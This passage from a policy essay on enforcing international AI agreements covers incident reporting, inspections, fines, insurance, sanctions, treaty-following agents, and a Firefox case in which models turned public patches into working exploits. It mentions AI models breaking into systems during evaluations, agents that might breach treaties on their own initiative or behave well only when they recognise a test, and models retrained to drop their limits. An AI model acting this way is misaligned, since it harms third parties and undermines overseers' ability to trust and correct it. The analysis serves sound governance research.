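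Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case, and probably in the Medicare case, came before the developer knew of the incident. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought notice forward by only six days in the Philadelphia case, though by at least 26 in the Medicare case. To shorten the rest of the delay, an agreement would have to specify how often developers must search their logs. If they had to search each month's logs within 30 days of the month's end and report within three days of finding something, no agency would wait much more than two months for notice of an incident that the search caught. Each agency would also need a monitored emergency address, since a warning in a general inbox can sit unread.

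One company's disclosure can prompt others to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a developer that has reported nothing may be careful or may not have looked.

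Outsiders also have trouble checking what a developer chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judges that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House, so those officials can dispute that judgement, but researchers and the public cannot. A confidential report to a regulator, with a public summary, would protect the affected organisations and still let someone independent check the details.

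Self-reporting will work less well for most deployers. OpenAI and Anthropic found these incidents by using their own AI systems to search enormous collections of logs. If the false tip had come from a small utility's agent running on a downloaded model, the utility might have kept no record, and there would have been no developer to alert the police.

### Trade secrets, state secrets and dependent regulators

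Laboratories and governments object that inspectors would steal what they saw. Under Whole-Lab Inspection, Chinese officials could read the code of American developers, and American officials could read the code of Chinese developers. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little. They argue that a country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway, because researchers move between companies and publish their work, and because either state can bribe employees or break into the laboratories' computers.

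The reply is fairly convincing for general ideas, which employees carry in their heads, but weaker for model weights and for details that a well-defended company can protect. Espionage is also slow and uncertain, while inspectors would have permission to look. An agreement could reduce the danger by letting inspectors test a model on the laboratory's machines without taking a copy. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read the code and report only possible violations, so that no foreign inspector would see the rest. Both countries would have to trust the same reviewer. More technical ways to check without revealing secrets are not yet reliable, and Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that a determined government could fake what its chips appeared to be doing.

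Another model is *managed access*, used in inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Inspectors can still look at pipes and test samples. With AI, most of the evidence is on the computers, so a host that could log them off could defeat the inspection. A better compromise would let inspectors choose which logs to examine and let the host black out names and figures that are irrelevant to the rule.

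Ordinary deployers also have secrets, since a hospital's logs contain medical histories and a police force's may identify informants. National regulators could inspect the logs without sharing them with foreign officials, and report only how many organisations they had visited and what share had broken the rules. Other countries would then have to decide whether to believe the regulators.

This raises the further objection that some political systems have no independent regulators. In China, the Communist Party can overrule any agency, and local officials have their own reasons to protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During a 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed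 the local authorities.

One proposed reply is to require that regulators be competent and subject to outside checks, rather than independent. China's civil nuclear regulators also answer to the Party, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some Chinese nuclear plants alongside them. An AI agreement could pair foreign inspectors with Chinese ones in the same way, and present the equipment and training it gave local officials as technical help. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches of suspected sites. The judge could prevent the host's officials from blocking a search and foreign inspectors from searching wherever they liked.

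The nuclear comparison is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which of its plants the IAEA may inspect, so these inspections do not test whether it would open a site it wanted to hide. Central inspection teams can get past a dishonest mayor, but if the central government itself cheats, other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies. Past nuclear treaties allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and banned interference with this monitoring. Satellites could help find a large secret data centre in China, but they could not show whether a police force in Hebei was using a downloaded model to rank protesters.

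American companies also have reason to worry that an administration might use inspections against its critics, since a federal judge found that the US government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Selecting sites at random gives some protection, because officials cannot then single out an opponent. But a regulator that follows up tips or concentrates on high-risk deployers has to use its judgement, so companies would need a way to challenge its choices in court.

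## Penalties, and holders who never sign

Inspectors who find a violation deter others only if a large enough penalty follows. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual model of this in 1968. A holder that cares only about money compares what it would gain by breaking a rule, *G*, with the penalty, *F*, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, *p*. It obeys the rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

With a 2% chance of inspection, the penalty must be more than 50 times the gain. Suppose the insurer in Lyon saves €200,000 a year by not having people oversee the model that prices its health cover. The fine would have to exceed €10 million for the insurer to lose money on average. If tips from staff raised the chance to 15%, a fine of €1.4 million would be enough.

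An inspection does not guarantee a penalty. If inspectors notice 80% of violations, regulators can prove 80% of those, and courts uphold 80% of the fines, a 2% chance of inspection becomes about a 1% chance of paying. To deter violations, the fine must then be nearly 100 times the gain. Many companies obey the law anyway, from habit or concern for their reputation, so smaller fines may deter them.

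### Holders who cannot pay, and states

A regulator cannot collect more than a holder owns. If a start-up's total assets are €1 million, a 2% chance of losing everything deters it only from violations worth less than €20,000. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. Very large companies are judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it far too little reason to be careful. According to an article in Lawfare, frontier developers spend too little on safety partly for this reason, and partly because they are racing each other and regulation is slow.

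Prison can deter people who have no money. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would punish researchers who did banned work on superintelligence, in proportion to the violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also suggest making compliance more attractive, as governments did in 1994 by setting up a centre to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Neither method works on people the authorities cannot identify or people in countries that will not prosecute.

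The formula works worst for states. No court can force a major power to pay a fine, and a government may value its lead in AI more than any amount of trade. If its leaders believe the lead will decide the next war, no economic penalty will be 50 times the gain. Punishing a state also harms the countries that do it, so each would prefer to leave it to others.

### Fines and lawsuits

The EU's AI Act sets its highest fines for banned practices, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most provider and deployer duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A small deployer with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks €120,000. If it has a 2% chance of being fined that amount each year, its expected annual loss is €2,400, less than the cost of having an employee check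 the system's logs for an hour a week. A company with a turnover of €50 billion risks €1.5 billion, which at the same odds is enough to deter violations worth up to €30 million.

Member states decide whether to fine their own public authorities, so the Lyon police might face no fine. Taxpayers would pay any fine they did face, and disciplining the officers responsible would probably be a stronger deterrent. No regulator can yet fine anyone for neglecting the duties on high-risk systems, because most of these duties do not begin until December 2027.

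Lawsuits don't require an inspector, because victims have their own reasons to look for whoever harmed them. In November 2025, seven families sued frontier developers, alleging that their chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). But victims can sue only if they know that AI harmed them and who was using it. A hospital that lost its records to an attacker with a downloaded copy of Kimi might never find the attacker. It could try to sue Moonshot, but it would have to prove that publishing the weights made the company liable, and then collect any damages in China.

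Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are slow and poorly equipped for such cases. Lawyers settle most of them without experts ever investigating what went wrong.

### Insurance and the proposed mutual

Insurance can reward care before anything goes wrong. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing €100 million of damage. An insurer that covered the loss would charge at least €1 million a year. If better safeguards halved the risk and the insurer could confirm this, it could charge half as much. The company would then have a reason to install those safeguards if they cost less than €500,000 a year, even if no regulator inspected it.

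Insurers already do this elsewhere. Nearly every US state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, and the insurers fund an institute that tests the safety of cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory cover for AI developers too, because an insurer that has to pay claims needs honest test results. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers strengthen American building codes by grading how strictly each community enforces them and setting prices accordingly. Cover would probably have to be compulsory for AI, because a company has little reason to insure against damage it could never pay for.

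Companies may struggle to buy this cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, although start-ups and specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

American nuclear power offers a way round this. Reddy explains that reactor operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could, from a pool of insurers that sent engineers to help prevent losses. If the costs of an accident at one reactor exceeded its cover, every operator would have to contribute. This gave operators a reason to watch one another, and is partly why they set up a body to improve safety across the industry. They have never had to make these joint payments. The law also caps the industry's total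 liability, so the public would bear the rest of the cost of a large enough accident.

The *Lawfare* article proposes something similar for frontier developers, who would share any catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. If one of five developers caused $60 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, the other four would owe $10 billion each. Careful developers would then have a financial reason to worry about careless ones. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers might respond by insuring one another, as many of the largest American law firms do even though they compete.

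Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose in their September 2026 article that developers create such a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. It would enforce safety standards, pay for shared safety research and have members review one another's incidents. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and so has a professional interest in this proposal. Still, a mutual would improve on the White House Accord, because developers would lose money if their rivals' controls failed.

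The mutual would have less influence over developers who did not join. Moonshot would probably stay out unless China made it join, and people who download models would not be members. If cover were compulsory, established developers could keep out a new competitor by refusing to insure it. The members' combined wealth would also limit what the mutual could pay. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes adding outside money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would help compensate victims of a cyberattack that cost $100 billion, but no payment could make up for a permanent loss of control over AI.

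### Cutting off contracts, chips and models

A government can refuse to buy from a company that breaks the rules. This hurts large suppliers more than most fines would, because they can lose years of revenue. The Pentagon has already excluded one company, Anthropic, though for insisting on limits rather than for breaking rules. An agreement should therefore specify which violations can make a company lose its contracts, and let the company appeal. This penalty doesn't deter a bank that sells nothing to the government, or a person running AI at home.

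Withdrawing chips or model access affects more holders and takes effect faster, as the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. It works only while the holder still needs the supplier. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model, but only at the right points in the supply chain. For example, a government can still stop the next shipment of chips.

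### Sanctions and force between states

Scher and colleagues would start by denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside their agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would turn to diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording is broad enough to include sabotage and military attack.

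Governments have used force in this way against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq then expanded a secret programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, says that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has had enormous drawbacks, including military confrontation. It adds that the effort was partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Large training runs need advanced chips, which are also hard to get, but copying a finished model does not require them.

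Force is also a poor threat against the states that matter most. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Leaders might accept that risk if they believed a data centre was about to produce something that could kill everyone. But they would have to be very sure of their intelligence, since satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing.

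| Penalty | Who it can deter | Who it misses | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act fines | Companies with enough money and business in the EU | Small companies facing rare inspections; public bodies that their state exempts | Not yet available for most high-risk duties |
| Lawsuits | Companies that victims can identify | Anonymous users; companies that cannot pay | Families' cases against developers |
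| Mutual insurance | Developers that join | Other developers and users of downloaded models | Only proposed for AI |
| Loss of public contracts | Companies that sell to governments | Everyone else | Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |
| Loss of chips or model access | Holders that rent models or need more chips | Holders that already have both | Chip export controls; the June 2026 suspension |
| Economic sanctions | States that depend on trade | States willing to bear the cost | Never for breaking an AI agreement |
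| Force | States too weak to retaliate | Nuclear-armed states | Never for breaking an AI agreement |

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

These penalties all come after a state has violated an agreement or started preparing to. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that would refuse to commit the violation. A *treaty-following* agent obeys its user unless doing so would breach a particular treaty its designers have told it to respect.

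Suppose two governments promise not to attack each other's power grids, and an officer tells an AI agent to shut down a substation in the other country. The agent would first look for clauses that might apply and consider what they could mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult the decisions of the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the attack was to break the treaty and refuse if the risk was above an agreed level.

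The main argument for treaty-following agents is that ordinary ones make treaties harder to keep. Unlike a soldier, an agent that cares only about obedience would not refuse an illegal order, tell a journalist or fear prison. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. An agent might also break a treaty on its own initiative to help its government, and other countries would not know whether it had acted on orders. If both sides used treaty-following agents, they could rely less on inspections, which armies resist because inspectors might learn their secrets.

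Governments might also tolerate these refusals better than refusals imposed by a supplier. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic deciding what Claude would do in a war. An agent that refused to break a treaty the United States had ratified would be following a decision of the American government.

In 2025, judges at an international law competition gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior marks but found their legal analysis weak. In another experiment, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law but did not follow that method themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, so competence may not be the main obstacle for long.

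Ensuring that an agent keeps following the treaty is harder. It might obey only when it recognises a test. The agent's government could change its behaviour with fine-tuning or hidden instructions, or plant false evidence about how other states interpret the treaty. The article describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots' answers.

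Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to ignore the treaty. Inspectors could check that the copy on a declared server matches the approved version, but an army could give every forbidden task to a single retrained copy on an undeclared server. The commitment is therefore most reliable when the developer keeps the weights and rents out the agent, but few armies would accept that for secret work.

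*Treaty-Following AI* deals mainly with agents that states use. It suggests that a treaty could require governments to pass laws making private agents follow the treaty too, and that companies could agree on common limits for their agents. These measures could reach a bank that rents its model, but they would not stop a criminal who downloads a model and removes its refusals.

### Pressure on countries that stay out

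Treaty members can make it expensive for other countries to stay out. Under the Montreal Protocol, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and a manufacturer gained less by moving there to escape the rules. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

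The members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. AI has the same problem on a much larger scale, because a customs officer cannot tell whether the designer of a car part used a forbidden model. Chips, however, have to cross a border physically, as refrigerators do, so Scher and colleagues would let members keep their AI chips under supervision and deny new ones to outsiders.

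The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, relies on publicity. Its assessors examine each country's laws and how well it enforces them. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran. It cannot fine anyone, but banks are warier of customers in listed countries, so a listing costs a country money even if it never agreed to the FATF's standards. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

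North Korea has been on the FATF's black list for more than a decade, which suggests that listing does little to a government that is already isolated. The FATF has never listed the United States, although in 2016 its own assessors found serious gaps in American rules on company ownership. Whoever kept a list for AI could be similarly lenient towards the countries with the most advanced models.

Trager and colleagues combine listing with trade limits in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies, by checking whether their regulators enforced agreed standards for civilian AI. Members would ban imports of goods that uncertified countries had made with AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation has a similar system. In 2021 the US aviation regulator decided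 that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until 2023.

This approach suits a world with many holders because assessors would examine one regulator instead of 10,000 deployers. It would also give companies in an uncertified country a reason to press their government for better rules. However, the import ban would face the customs problem that defeated the broader Montreal ban, unless officials blocked whole categories of goods. Blocking all electronics from China, for example, would also hurt the countries that imposed the block. The proposal leaves out military AI, and certification would not stop a person in a certified country from misusing a downloaded model in private.

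American and Chinese experts in a dialogue convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have discussed whether their governments could work together against criminals who misuse AI. Neither government has much to gain from these criminals, so the two might share warnings about an attack even if they could not agree on limits for their own laboratories.

### Preparing for AI that no agreement reaches

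Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should not count on keeping dangerous AI scarce. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, protecting model weights and adding safeguards. She agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks a lasting attempt to deny them access would fail and would require ever more surveillance.

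Toner's argument depends on the difference between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced model of any year takes enormous computing power to train, so governments can find the few organisations able to build it. The cost of reaching a given level of ability then falls quickly. If it fell by two-thirds a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.2 million four years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a related argument about a year earlier and added that restrictions also block beneficial uses.

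Toner calls the months before an ability spreads an *adaptation buffer* and proposes using them to prepare for it. Power grid operators could learn what attacks to expect and change their systems. Software companies could build the newest models into their security tools, and governments could plan how to recover from a major attack. Against engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories that can expand quickly. Many of these measures require neither AI nor a foreign government's consent.

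Preparation also changes the deterrence formula, because better defences reduce what an attacker can gain even if nobody knows who the attacker is. An attacker in a country that will not prosecute has almost no chance of being punished, so no penalty is large enough to deter them. But if repairing a flaw cut the gain from $1 million to $10,000, many attacks would no longer be worth the effort.

Toner still wants developers to delay publishing dangerous models for a short time, because the delay lengthens the buffer. The security researcher Saxe goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), arguing that wide access can favour defenders because they outnumber attackers, have more chips and can check their own software before releasing it. But these advantages help only if defenders can install the repairs before attackers strike.

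### What happened to Firefox

The web browser Firefox provides a real-world test of this strategy. Its maker, Mozilla, was one of the defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months combined (about 420), according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering out their mistakes.

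But a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends the finished update to users, and the time between is called the *patch gap*. Exploiting this gap used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks without human help. It did the same for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

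A few months later, anyone could download a model with similar skills. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

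GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use this to steal passwords or the browser data that keeps people logged in to websites. In one attempt, the model used an upcoming fix to find a way into Firefox's memory, but the browser's other protections stopped it from reading the target file. It then diagnosed the failures, dropped approaches that did not work and added stages until the attack succeeded. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

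A first attack would cost more than $1,000. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that Mozilla did not know about. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although a better model might succeed. Even so, a criminal group could recover $100,000 from a successful attack on a browser with 200 million users, and then pay only about $1,000 for each new version.

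The Firefox case supports Toner's claim that early access is valuable, since Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws before GLM-5.3 existed. But finding flaws faster was not enough, because attackers could learn from each repair before users received it. If Mozilla published a fix on Monday and sent it to users the following Monday, an attacker who needed two days to build an attack would have five days to use it. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to send them, and to release updates more often. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but the fastest attack took half a day to build.

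Most organisations will find this harder than Mozilla does. Mozilla can update its users' browsers over the internet, while a water company may have to shut down a pump to update its controls. If the company installed updates every three months, attackers could have weeks to exploit the flaw that each published fix reveals. It might complete only one or two rounds of repairs in a buffer of four to seven months, and it would first have to learn that the danger existed. Preparation therefore requires money and engineers for the slowest operators, as well as early access for the best ones.

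Other dangers may be harder to prepare for. Scher and colleagues expect AI to enable some attacks that are cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. People can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be patched, because a new vaccine takes months to test and distribute. Toner accepts that preparation might fail if AI advances very quickly or if several new threats arrive together. She also says her argument does not apply to AI that escapes human control, which people have no experience of adapting to.

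An agreement could give defenders more time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners. That was long enough for two Firefox updates. A 90-day delay would allow about 12 and give a water company that updates quarterly one chance to update, but every developer of models with that ability would have to observe the delay.
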